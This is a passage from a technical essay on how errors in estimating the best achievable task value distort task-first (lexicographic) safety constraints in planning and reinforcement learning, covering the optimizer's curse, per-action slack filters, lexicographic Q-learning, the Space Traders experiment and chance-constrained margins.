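γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions, errors of up to 1 point and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.6. If it happens at every state, the excess x settles where x = 0.9x + 0.6, which gives 6. An approximator that is never wrong by more than 1 point, and is right on average, could in this way use up more than half of the robot's tolerance.

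The bias also depends on how many actions are about equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and small in games with few good moves. In their experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal, for a reward of 1. With one kind of approximator, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1. A task-first rule that took V̂ from such a learner would require performance that no policy could achieve.

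Random rewards and transitions also add noise. van Hasselt (2010) showed in *Double Q-learning* that they cause large overestimates even when the algorithm stores each Q-value exactly in a table. The bias fades with unlimited experience in a table, but a network of fixed size may keep some error however long it trains.

The same paper proposed a remedy, the double estimator. It splits the data in two, uses one half to choose the action that looks best, and estimates that action's value from the other half. The luck that made the action look best in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, but it is too low whenever a worse action has some chance of being chosen, because it then averages in true values below the maximum. If all actions are equally good, the double estimator is unbiased, and this is the case where the ordinary maximum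 does worst.

The method Skalse and colleagues use for ranked objectives comes in both versions, so switching from one to the other may change the sign of the error in the best value even if the designer keeps the same tolerance.

### Policies that fall short of the best

No policy is worth more than V*, so if the planner trains one policy on the task alone, measures its value accurately and uses that as its estimate of the best value, the error can only be negative or zero. The error is usually negative early in training, as it was when the task-only policy had reached 80 out of a possible 100. The other policies then had to keep 90% of 80, which is 72, so they could fall 28 points short of the true best instead of 10.

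More training doesn't always close the gap. The policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues improves a policy by making small adjustments to its parameters and records the task score once it stops rising. The policy may then be better than similar policies but worse than a very different one. If the robot's learner gets stuck at 92, the required value is 82, the effective tolerance is 18 and the harm is 2.4 instead of 4. However, the customer may lose up to 8 points more task value than agreed.

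Tests of language models show how large such shortfalls can be. A model's score depends on its prompt, tools, computing budget and scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it act in a loop. Evaluators call getting the best performance out of a model elicitation, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation applies only to one test configuration. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. If a designer had taken 33% as the best achievable score and allowed a loss of 10 points, an agent could have passed at 23%, about 39 points below the model's high-elicitation score.

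The problem persists with newer models. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models at large computing budgets on several benchmarks and found that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate agents, especially those built on newer models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* counts seven benchmarks and points out that a score measured while performance is still rising with compute is a minimum. Even the larger budgets don't reach the agents' best performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single scaffold and a deliberately simple protocol, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

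Underestimating the best value is the safer error for harm, provided the designer tests everything the same way. If the designer instead estimates the best value with a large budget and tests the low-harm candidates with a small one, the candidates look worse than they are, which has the same effect as overestimating the best value.

Harder elicitation can also produce an overestimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used only twelve tasks from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If a model solves half of such problems on average, its score on twelve of them has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who tried ten equally good scaffolds and reported the best score could overstate the model's performance by roughly 20 points if the scaffolds' errors were independent. The errors usually won't be independent, since all ten scaffolds face the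 same tasks, but a thorough search on a small test can still turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

### Solvers that stop early

An exact model of the task eliminates sampling noise, but large problems may take too long to solve completely. A solver that stops early typically returns the value of the best solution it has found and a bound that no solution can beat. The true optimum lies between them, so the error is negative if V̂ is the solution's value and positive if V̂ is the bound.

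The search algorithms in Miura and colleagues' experiments use the bound. They start with optimistic guesses of the remaining cost and raise them during the search, so their estimates approach the true lowest cost from below. Stopping within ε of the optimum can therefore leave ε of the slack unused. Adding ε to the resulting limit would prevent this, but could add up to ε of extra cost.

Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, takes the other side. It lets users rank objectives and set tolerances on each, and it optimises them in order. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives*, a page of its manual, gives the starting point for the tolerance in a minimisation problem as

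base value = max{ best solution, bound + |best solution| × relative gap, bound + absolute gap }

The gaps are the user's stopping criteria, the distance between solution and bound at which the solver may stop. Rodríguez Heck (2023), in *Hidden Gems*, a talk at a Gurobi user event, completes the formula:

limit = base value + max{ relative tolerance × |base value|, absolute tolerance }

So the optimality gap is added to the tolerance, but only the looser of the two kinds of tolerance applies. Suppose the task is to minimise delivery time, the relative gap is 0.5%, and the solver stops with a solution of 100 minutes and a bound of 99.6. The base value is 100.1, and a tolerance of 10 gives a limit of 110.1. The true minimum is between 99.6 and 100, so the later objectives may add as much as 10.1 to 10.5 minutes to it.

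The base value is never below the best solution, which is never below the true minimum. Within the model, any error by Gurobi therefore leaves more room for reducing harm than the designer specified. The excess is small if the solver reaches its target gap. If it hits a time limit first, with a solution of 100 and a bound of 80, the true minimum is between 80 and 100. The constraint then allows values up to 110, so the allowed loss could be anything from 10 to 30.

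In *Multi-objective optimization*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, a user describes the smaller effect. The user had set both tolerances to 10⁻¹⁰, but the first objective still worsened from 2021.126 to 2023.342 when the solver optimized the second. The relative gap was 0.5%, which by the formula allows the first objective to worsen by about 10. Reducing the gap to 0.001% made the loss smaller.

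These rules apply to mixed-integer programs, where some variables must be whole numbers, as when an agent has to commit to one action per state. For ordinary linear programs, including the occupation-measure program that finds the best randomised policy, Gurobi ignores the relative tolerance. It treats the absolute tolerance as a limit on reduced costs, the loss in the first objective per unit of a variable, and fixes variables on that basis. An absolute tolerance of 10 therefore doesn't cap the total loss at 10. Anyone who wants the task-first rule should write the constraint V(π) ≥ V̂ − δ into the model explicitly. The manual instead suggests adding a dummy whole-number variable, which restores the mixed-integer behavior but makes the problem much slower to solve.

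### Low-harm policies that pass by luck

Selection has a second effect when the planner tests which policies meet the task requirement. Assume V̂ is exactly right, so the robot needs 90, and the planner has 20 policies that do less harm than the middle route but are worth 85. The errors in its value estimates have a standard deviation of 4. A policy worth 85 passes if its error is at least +5, which happens 10.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 89%.

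The rule then selects that policy, since it does the least harm among those that passed. Its score will average about 92, although its true value is 85. This gap arises even though every individual score was unbiased, because the rule selects for low harm, which tends to go with low task value. The policies most likely to be selected are therefore those that could pass only if their scores overestimated their true value.

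This error reduces both the task value the customer gets and the damage to the paintwork, so it works against the optimizer's curse. But harm scores are usually noisy too, and the rule picks the policy with the lowest one. If ten qualifying policies are equally harmful and the planner's harm measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen policy's harm will be 1.54 higher than its score, on average. The planner's report can therefore overstate both task performance and safety.

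Whether the two selection effects cancel depends on how the planner divides its search between fast and safe routes. Suppose it tests 100 versions of the fast route, each worth 100, and one middle route worth 90, all with the same independent noise, and sets the requirement 10 below the highest score. The middle route would pass if the scores were exact, but with noise it passes only if its own error is at least as large as the largest of the other 100, which has a 1 in 101 chance. If the planner also tested 100 versions of the middle route, the chance that at least one passed would be one half. A planner that searches hard for performance and only briefly for safety will therefore tend to conclude that safer routes perform too poorly to meet the requirement.

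### What the corrections cost

No estimator of the best value is unbiased for every problem. van Hasselt (2013) outlines the reason. As the candidates' true values change, the highest value has a kink wherever a different candidate becomes the best, but the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly, so the two can't match everywhere. A correction can therefore reduce the bias or reverse its sign, but it can't remove the bias for every problem.

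The simplest correction is to pick the winner and then test it again on fresh data. If a simulator is available, this takes little extra compute. With 100 candidates and 100 runs each, another 100 runs on the winner add 1% to the total number of runs. The fresh score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value, but it underestimates V* on average because the winner may not be the best policy.

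The fresh score may be further off than the score it replaces. With three alternatives separated by one σ, wrong choices lower the fresh score by at least 0.27σ on average, whereas the winner's original score was at most 0.27σ too high. The 2013 paper proves that such reversals exist for every form of cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and takes turns choosing on some and measuring on the rest. It also reinterprets an older experiment with a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Picking the best settings and reporting their score gave an estimate of 41.7%, and nested cross-validation gave 54.2%. The original researchers attributed the second figure to smaller training sets, but van Hasselt attributes it to the general downward bias in estimated performance.

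When fresh data are hard to get, the planner has to split the data it has between choosing and measuring. Using more of the data to choose makes the right choice more likely but makes the measurement noisier. Double Q-learning has the same tradeoff and also has to store two sets of values, but the sign of its bias is predictable when the underlying estimates are unbiased. Knowing the sign is useful for the task-first rule because the harm curve is convex, so an overestimate adds at least as much harm as an equal underestimate removes.

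Shrinkage uses all the data for both purposes. It pulls each score x towards the average m of the group:

corrected score = m + k(x − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If all candidates are equally good, τ is 0, every corrected score equals the average, and the optimizer's curse disappears. If τ and σ are both 4, k is 1/2, and a top score of 114 in a group averaging 100 is corrected to 107. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, and the planner knows the right distribution of true values, the winner's corrected score is right on average no matter how the planner selected the winner. That score still tends to fall slightly below V*, for the same reason a fresh test does.

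The method also helps screen out low-harm policies that score well by luck. For example, if a group averages 84 and k is 0.5, a policy in it that scores 92 gets a corrected score of 88, which is below the required 90.

Shrinkage requires an assumption about how widely the policies' true values are spread. If the planner believes that τ is 12 when all the candidates are equal, k is 0.9 and nine-tenths of the excess remains. If one route is truly worth 114 in a field that averages 100, shrinking by half puts it at 107 on average, and the customer loses 7 points of protection. Planners can estimate τ from the spread of the scores, but the estimate is poor with three routes and better with hundreds. There is some evidence that the approach tolerates wrong assumptions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report less bias and better interval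 coverage than existing methods, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data substantially violated the model's assumptions. An exceptional policy outside the assumed spread is still hard to estimate, and that policy determines V*.

Retesting and shrinkage both tend to underestimate the best performance, which can make the constraint too loose. In the telecommunications problem, if the true minimum is the fresh-sample figure of 9.98, using the optimistic figure of 9.22 could cut a 15% tolerance to 6%. Using 9.98 sets the limit at 11.48 and preserves the full tolerance. But if the true minimum is 9.22, that limit lets the network cost 24% more than necessary.

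## Tolerances applied to each action

The task-first rule puts one limit on the expected total task value, V(π) ≥ V̂ − δ. Many planning and learning methods instead give every action its own small tolerance. In each state, the agent rules out the actions that would lose more task value than the tolerance allows and takes the least harmful of the rest. This takes less computation than a limit on the total, and it suits agents that learn the value of actions by trial and error. But it relies on an estimate of the best value in every state, and an error too small to matter in a total can cause a lot of damage when the agent repeats it for hundreds of steps.

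### How the filter works

Wray and colleagues call their algorithm lexicographic value iteration. The planner first ignores harm and computes Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Q(s, a) is the expected task value of taking a in s and then acting as well as possible for the task. The planner starts with a guess at each state's value and calculates each Q(s, a) as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. It then sets each state's value to the highest Q(s, a) in that state, and repeats both steps until the values converge.

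An action's gap is the task value the agent loses by taking it once:

g(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in that state. The planner keeps only the actions whose gap is at most a small number η. It then runs value iteration again with harm in place of reward, choosing only among the actions it kept. With more than two objectives, it filters the remaining actions again before moving on to the next objective.

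Suppose the delivery robot now works around the clock and picks a speed at every step, with γ = 0.95. A reward of 5 at every step adds up to 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, so three of these speeds have the same totals as the three routes, and the gentle speed is new.

| Speed | Reward per step | Harm per step | Gap | Total task value | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
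| Middle | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90 | 4 |
| Gentle | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 80 | 2 |
| Slow | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 70 | 0 |

The gap measures the loss from a single action, after which the robot goes fast again. One step at middle speed has a Q-value of 4.5 + 0.95 × 100 = 99.5, which is 0.5 below the best. With η = 0.5, the robot may go at fast or middle speed, and it always chooses middle speed because that does less harm. The result is the same as under the task-first rule with a tolerance of 10.

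### Why η is (1 − γ)δ

The match isn't a coincidence. Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ, which is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 here, and prove that the total loss then never exceeds δ. Let π be any policy that uses only the actions the filter kept, let V*(s) be the best task value from state s, and let V_π(s) be the task value of π from there. The action π takes in s has a gap of at most η, so

V*(s) ≤ η + E[ R(s, π(s)) + γV*(s′) ]

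where s′ is the next state. The same inequality holds at s′, so V*(s′) can be replaced by η plus the next reward plus γ times the best value one step later. Each replacement adds another η with one more factor of γ in front, and another of π's own rewards. The leftover V* term shrinks to nothing, which leaves

V*(s) ≤ η(1 + γ + γ² + …) + V_π(s) = η/(1 − γ) + V_π(s)

With η = (1 − γ)δ, the loss V*(s) − V_π(s) is at most δ from every state. The robot reaches this limit because it gives up 0.5 at every step and loses exactly 10. Skalse and colleagues use a similar problem, with one state and two actions, to show that no smaller bound is possible.

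Tracking the actual gaps instead of their upper limit turns the inequality into an equation:

V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The total loss is the discounted sum of the gaps at each step. The task-first rule limits this sum, while the filter limits each gap separately.

The tolerance per action, η, shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. A total tolerance δ of 10 gives an η of 0.5 at γ = 0.95, 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. If the task has no discounting, the formula gives zero, and the agent is not allowed to deviate at all. If the task is certain to end within T steps, the same argument supports using δ/T instead.

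### Errors in the action values

Now suppose that the planner's Q-values are wrong by up to ε. If it underestimates the best action by ε and overestimates another by ε, the second action looks 2ε closer to the best than it is. The filter can therefore keep an action whose true gap is η + 2ε. Putting that into the proof in place of η gives a total loss of up to

(η + 2ε)/(1 − γ) = δ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.25, the loss in task value can reach 10 + 0.5/0.05 = 20, double what the designer accepted. The robot loses this much if it scores the fast speed at 99.75 instead of 100 and the gentle speed at 99.25 instead of 99. The estimated gap is then 0.5, so the filter keeps the gentle speed. The robot uses it at every step, and its task value falls to 80. Harm also falls, to 2, so it is the customer who loses from this error.

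The opposite error raises harm. If the robot overestimates the value of the fast speed by 0.25 and underestimates that of the middle speed by 0.25, the middle speed appears to have a gap of 1. The filter drops it, the robot goes fast all the time, and harm rises from 4 to 10. The filter is certain to keep an action only if its true gap is at most η − 2ε. Here that limit is zero, so with errors of 0.25 on values near 100, the designer can't rely on the filter to keep any action worse than the best one.

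This is much worse than an error of the same size under a limit on the total. If the robot can randomise and evaluates its policies correctly, overestimating the best total by 0.25 raises harm only from 4 to 4.15. Under the filter, the loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. To keep the total loss within twice the tolerance, the planner's ε must be at most η/2, which is 0.05 for the robot at γ = 0.99 with the same tolerance of 10.

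Errors can increase harm even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose the robot passes many doorways, each with its own Q-values, and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.25 and 0.25. The middle speed's true gap is exactly η, so the filter drops it in half the doorways. The filter keeps the gentle speed with probability zero. The robot therefore goes fast in half the doorways, and its harm averages 7. Under the total limit, an overestimate of 5 was needed to cause that much harm.

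An error that all actions in a state share leaves the gaps unchanged. This partly protects a planner with a model of the building, because all four speeds lead to the same next doorway, and a mistake about that doorway's value affects them equally. A learner that stores a separate value for each action has less protection. The maximum in the gap formula also tends to be too high when the Q-values are noisy, which makes the filter more likely to drop low-harm actions.

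### Tolerance the filter can't use

The filter can also cause unnecessary harm when every Q-value is exact. Suppose a vase stands in the robot's path only at the first step, and driving around it reduces the return by 0.6. That is more than η, so the filter removes the detour and the robot breaks the vase. If the robot took the detour and went fast everywhere else, it would lose only 0.6 in total, out of an allowance of 10. The result would be the same if the vase were a thousand times more valuable, because the filter's test doesn't include harm.

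The filter's policy can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the same total tolerance. Miura and colleagues credit this result to *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015). The bound on the total loss of task value still holds in such cases, but it does not limit the harm.

A strict ordering doesn't have this problem. With η = 0, the filter keeps exactly the actions that are optimal for the task, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such lexicographic problems have a single policy that is optimal from every state. They contrast this with constrained MDPs, where the best choice in one state can depend on what the agent does in others. A positive tolerance creates the same dependence. Whether the robot can take the detour and still perform the task well enough depends on how much performance it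 gives up elsewhere, which the filter can't account for.

The filter can also make harm jump when the tolerance changes slightly. If the designer cuts the tolerance from 10 to 9, η falls to 0.45 and the filter removes the middle speed everywhere. This raises harm from 4 to 10, even if the robot may randomise.

The sudden jumps that Miura and colleagues saw in their search-and-rescue problem came from lexicographic value iteration, which applies the tolerance to each action. The problem used a four-by-four grid in which half the locations might contain a survivor. They tested the same tolerance values with a method that applies the tolerance to the total, although a tolerance of 1 per action is looser than a tolerance of 1 in total. With a large enough tolerance, both methods found the policy that uses the least fuel.

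The filter did better in their racing experiments. On one of three tracks, it failed to give up any time to improve the other two objectives, but its scores on those weren't much worse. On the other two tracks, its scores were about as good as those of the optimal policies, though they fluctuated more as the tolerance changed. The vase example shows how badly the filter can do, but these results suggest that it often comes close to the optimum. To find out which case applies, a designer also has to solve the problem with a limit on the total, at least on a small version of the task.

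### Learning the action values

An agent without a model of its surroundings has to learn its Q-values. Skalse and colleagues developed lexicographic Q-learning, in which the agent keeps one set of Q-values per objective. It updates the task values in the usual way, but when it updates the harm values, it considers only next actions whose task value is within a tolerance τ of the best.

They prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Rewards must also be discounted, unless every policy is certain to end the task. The last condition is that τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. (If two actions tie exactly, that gap is zero and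 no tolerance qualifies, so the condition makes sense only for actions with different values.)

Skalse and colleagues call this condition quite strong, since the smallest gap generally can't be known in advance. The condition also conflicts with the purpose of a safety tolerance. The smallest gap for the robot is 0.5, so τ has to be below 0.5, and the filter then keeps only the fast speed. The robot does 10 units of harm, as it would with no tolerance. In this theorem, the tolerance lets the learner recognise ties despite noisy estimates, but it can't reduce harm, because a tolerance large enough to do so would break the condition.

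For larger tolerances, the guarantee is weaker. The loss on the first objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as that of Wray and colleagues. The result on the second objective is also at most τ/(1 − γ) worse than under a strict ordering. For the robot with τ = 0.5, this limits harm to 10 + 10 = 20, but even the fast speed causes only 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee compares the agent with one that has no tolerance, while the designer wants to know how close the agent comes to the least harm possible within the tolerance. It doesn't cover a third objective, which can take any value.

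Skalse and colleagues note that the agent's policy might switch back and forth forever if an action's gap exactly equals the tolerance and the action is better on the next objective. They think this is unlikely. An exact match is unlikely to arise by chance, but some designers choose the smallest tolerance that avoids all harm, which can create one. For the robot, that tolerance is a total of 30, which gives an η of 1.5, exactly the gap of the slow speed. A designer who calculates the tolerance this way should add a margin for noise in the Q-values.

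### The Space Traders experiment

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) measured how often noisy value estimates lead an agent to the wrong policy. Their test problem, Space Traders, is small enough to list every deterministic policy. The agent flies a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. It must take as little time as possible while keeping the probability of completing the round trip at 0.88 or higher. In this problem, success corresponds to task performance and time corresponds to harm.

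Choosing one of three actions on each of two legs gives nine policies. The last column shows how large an error in the estimated success rate would put a policy on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Expected time | Error that misclassifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 | below −0.12 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 | below −0.02 |
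| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 | below −0.02 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | +0.03 or more |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12.0 | +0.03 or more |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.6 | +0.07 or more |
| Teleport | Direct | 0.765 | 6.7 | +0.115 or more |
| Direct | Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 | +0.115 or more |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.7225 | 0 | +0.1575 or more |

The correct policy is to fly direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. An underestimate of slightly more than 0.02 makes the agent reject this policy. An overestimate of 0.03 makes it accept either policy that combines the teleporter with the indirect route. Both are faster than the correct policy, so the agent chooses one of them and fails on 15% of its trips instead of 10%.

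Ding and colleagues tested four methods, with twenty trials of 20,000 episodes for each. The baseline was a form of Q-learning that chooses an action separately at each planet. The second method used the same algorithm but gave a reward of −1 for failed trips and adjusted the threshold to match. The third maintained running statistics on all episodes, including those in which the agent never reached planet B. The fourth picked one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and followed it to the end, so the agent had to estimate only nine pairs of numbers. They ran each method with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and again with a rate that fell steadily to zero.

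| Method | Right policy, constant rate | Final policy below 0.88, constant rate | Right policy, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics on all episodes | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing whole policies | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The baseline fails even with accurate values, for the same reason as in the vase example. Once the agent reaches planet B, it considers only the return leg. The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which clears the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always takes it. From planet A, only the indirect route out then keeps the overall success rate above 0.88, so the agent settles on a trip that takes 19.9 instead of 14.5. The lower noise under the decaying rate made the agent settle on this slower trip more consistently,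 in all twenty trials.

The method that chooses whole policies has no such flaw, so noise must account for its six failures, and a rough calculation gives about that many. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, each new outcome counts for 1% of the estimate and older ones gradually fade, which makes the estimate about as noisy as an average over 200 trips. Its standard deviation is about 0.021 for a success rate of 0.90 and 0.025 for 0.85, so errors of 0.02 or 0.03 are common. At any given moment, the agent has about a 17% chance of rejecting the right policy and about a 12% chance of admitting each of the two nearest wrong ones. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, it picks the right policy about 64% of the time, or in about 13 trials out of 20, close to the 14 that Ding and colleagues counted.

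Larger errors also occurred. In one trial, after a lucky run of successes, the estimated success rate of flying direct both ways twice rose above the threshold, although the true rate is only 0.81.

A decaying learning rate removed the noise in all three of the other methods, but two of them failed on modified versions of the task. Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, so that the correct policy was to go out indirectly and return directly. The method with statistics on all episodes still chose the old policy in all twenty trials with a decaying rate. When they added an intermediate stop on the direct route out, the method with a penalty for failure never found the correct policy at a constant rate. Choosing whole policies avoids both problems but works only for tiny tasks, because three actions and ten states already give 59,049 policies. A decaying learning rate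 also has a drawback, since an agent that has stopped learning can't adjust when its surroundings change.

The threshold of 0.88 is absolute, so errors in estimating the best achievable success rate don't affect it. All the failures came from errors in the candidates' estimated values. A relative rule, such as "within 0.12 of the best", would normally add noise from the estimate of the best value. In Space Traders it would add very little, because the most reliable policy always succeeds, so its estimated success rate has no noise once learned. In a task where even the best policy sometimes fails, the agent would face both kinds of error.

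### Too tight to be useful, too loose to finish

Critics call the safe setting, η = (1 − γ)δ, impractical. Tercan and Prabhu say slacks small enough for the guarantee are "generally too tight to allow user preferences". They report that Pineda and colleagues saw the same problem but thought the algorithm could still be useful in practice if the user ignored the bound. Wray and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case, in which the action chosen in every state is as far from the best as its tolerance permits, and say users can relax it.

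Relaxing the constraint is reasonable when harmful shortcuts are rare. If the robot meets only one vase, an η of 0.6 saves the vase and lowers task performance by 0.6. But the same η applies in every state, and for some tasks no single value works. Suppose a robot earns 100 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.95. The straight route takes two moves and crosses a rug, and a detour around the rug takes four. At the start, the straight route is worth 95 and the detour 85.7, a gap of 9.3. Bumping into a wall, which leaves the robot where it is, has a gap of only 4.75, because the calculation assumes that the robot will take the straight route immediately afterwards. Any η large enough to allow the detour therefore also allows the robot to keep bumping into the wall.

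An η below 4.75 makes the robot cross the rug. An η between 4.75 and 9.3 rules out the detour but lets the robot bump into the wall forever, which keeps the rug clean. Above 9.3, the robot may take the detour, but it may also keep bumping into walls, which is just as harmless, so the constraint doesn't make it finish the task. The task-first rule with a total tolerance of 10 prevents this by requiring a value of at least 85, which allows the detour but rules out standing still, which is worth 0.

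Tercan and Prabhu found this kind of failure in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a family of methods that uses either slacks or fixed thresholds. Their maze has a reward only at the goal and penalties on some tiles. The original algorithm caps each Q-value at a fixed threshold and treats all actions that reach it as equally good. Discounting makes every move except the last worth less than the goal, so only the last move reaches the threshold. The agent therefore heads for the goal and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

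Tercan and Prabhu trace the failure to combining a first objective that gives a reward only at the end with a second that gives the agent no reason to get there. The failure did not appear in earlier tests because their second objective was to save time, which pushes the agent to finish, as it also does in Space Traders. An objective of reducing harm usually doesn't push the agent to finish, since an agent that stands still rarely breaks anything. A task-first agent with a goal to reach is therefore likely to run into this problem. They also cite earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues in which the algorithm failed when the first objective gave rewards along the way. They propose a policy-gradient method as a replacement.

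Neural networks add approximation error to the noise from chance events, and Ding and colleagues expect the problems they found with tables of values to be more common in deep learning. Li and Czarnecki applied a deep version of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning to urban driving. Tercan and Prabhu report that Li and Czarnecki found that capping the Q-values introduces a bias that is especially troublesome with neural networks, and that Li and Czarnecki switched from fixed thresholds to slacks.

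Skalse and colleagues tested a deep-learning version of their method in three environments, with safety ranked first and reward second. In a pole-balancing task with a safe zone, it earned more reward than the other methods that learned a fairly safe policy. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where the environment moved the agent in a random direction a tenth of the time, it was the safest method but earned no reward. At a busy road intersection, it and every other method they tried had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random.

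## Chance constraints on an estimated threshold

An agent that relies on an estimate of the best task value can't be certain of staying within its tolerance, but the designer can require it to do so with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. This kind of requirement is called a chance constraint. Charnes and Cooper introduced the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for planning over time under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they showed that under certain conditions a planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. For the task-first rule, the replacement moves the required task value up or down by a margin, depending on whether the designer wants to protect the task or prevent harm.

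### The margin for normal errors

Suppose the error e = V̂ − V* is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and the planner scores every candidate policy correctly. The customer has agreed to lose at most δ, so the true task value must be at least V* − δ. The planner doesn't know V*, so it requires V̂ − δ + m, where m is the margin. If giving up more task value would reduce harm further, an agent that can randomise ends up exactly at the required value:

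V(π) = V̂ − δ + m = (V* − δ) + (e + m)

The customer's floor therefore holds if e ≥ −m. For a normal error this has probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. To allow a violation probability of only p, the planner needs

m = zσ, where Φ(z) = 1 − p

so z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 2.326 for 99%. Control engineers use the same formula. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024) tightens each limit on a controlled system by a normal quantile times the standard deviation of the error in the direction of that limit.

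With no margin, an agent that aims exactly at V̂ − δ breaks the customer's floor with probability Φ(0), or one half, even though the estimate is unbiased. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021), a worked example from control engineering, gives the same probability that a system exactly at its limit, with normal noise and no margin, will violate the limit at the next step.

Better data make the violations smaller but no less frequent. If σ falls from 3 to 0.3, the average shortfall when a violation occurs falls from 2.4 to 0.24, but violations still occur in half of cases. The same frequency holds for any error distribution in which overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. If V̂ is instead the highest of ten noisy scores for equally good policies, it falls below V* only when all ten errors are negative, which happens about one time in a thousand, so the agent nearly always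 does more harm than the designer intended.

### Protecting the task or preventing harm

If the delivery robot has V̂ = V* = 100, δ = 10, σ = 3 and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.9, so the robot must reach a task value of 94.9. Its effective tolerance is 5.1 instead of 10, and its harm is about 7.0 instead of 4. The estimate is exactly right here, so all of the extra harm comes from the margin.

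A designer who worries about harm instead wants to guarantee that estimation error doesn't push harm above the intended h(δ). This needs an effective tolerance of at least δ, so the requirement must not exceed V* − δ. For 95% confidence, the planner subtracts the margin zσ and requires V̂ − δ − zσ = 85.1. The robot's harm is then about 3.0, but the customer gets 85.1 instead of the agreed 90.

A margin that protects one guarantee makes the other fail most of the time. If the planner adds zσ, harm exceeds h(δ) whenever e is above −zσ, which happens 95% of the time. If it subtracts zσ, the robot falls below the customer's floor 95% of the time. With no margin, any nonzero error breaks exactly one of the two guarantees.

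*(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* remarks that choosing a confidence below 50% "does not make sense", because it loosens the constraint. This advice is sensible when the constraint keeps the system safe, but in the task-first rule the constraint protects the task, so the designer limits harm by loosening it. An engineer who tightens it out of habitual caution will increase the harm.

Tightening also makes it more likely that no policy qualifies. Without a margin, the requirement exceeds V* only if the planner overestimates V* by more than 10, which has a 0.04% probability when σ is 3. With the margin, an overestimate of 5.1 is enough, and the probability rises to 4.6%.

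### When both guarantees can hold

Both promises can hold if they refer to different amounts. Let L be the largest task loss the customer will accept, and S the smallest tolerance that brings harm down to an acceptable level. The planner requires V̂ − t and has to choose t. An agent exactly at this requirement loses V* − (V̂ − t) = t − e, which is also its effective tolerance. The designer therefore wants

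S ≤ t − e ≤ L

The right-hand inequality holds with 95% confidence if t ≤ L − zσ, and the left-hand one if t ≥ S + zσ. A suitable t exists only if

L − S ≥ 2zσ

which is about 9.9 for σ = 3. If the robot's harm must not exceed 4, S is 10, so the customer has to accept a loss of up to 19.9, and the planner sets t to 14.9. If the customer accepts no more than 15, the best compromise is t = 12.5, and each promise then holds only about 80% of the time.

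An error can't be too high and too low at once, so the probability that either guarantee fails is the sum of the two failure probabilities. With a gap of exactly 2zσ, both guarantees hold 90% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires z = 1.96 and a gap of 11.8.

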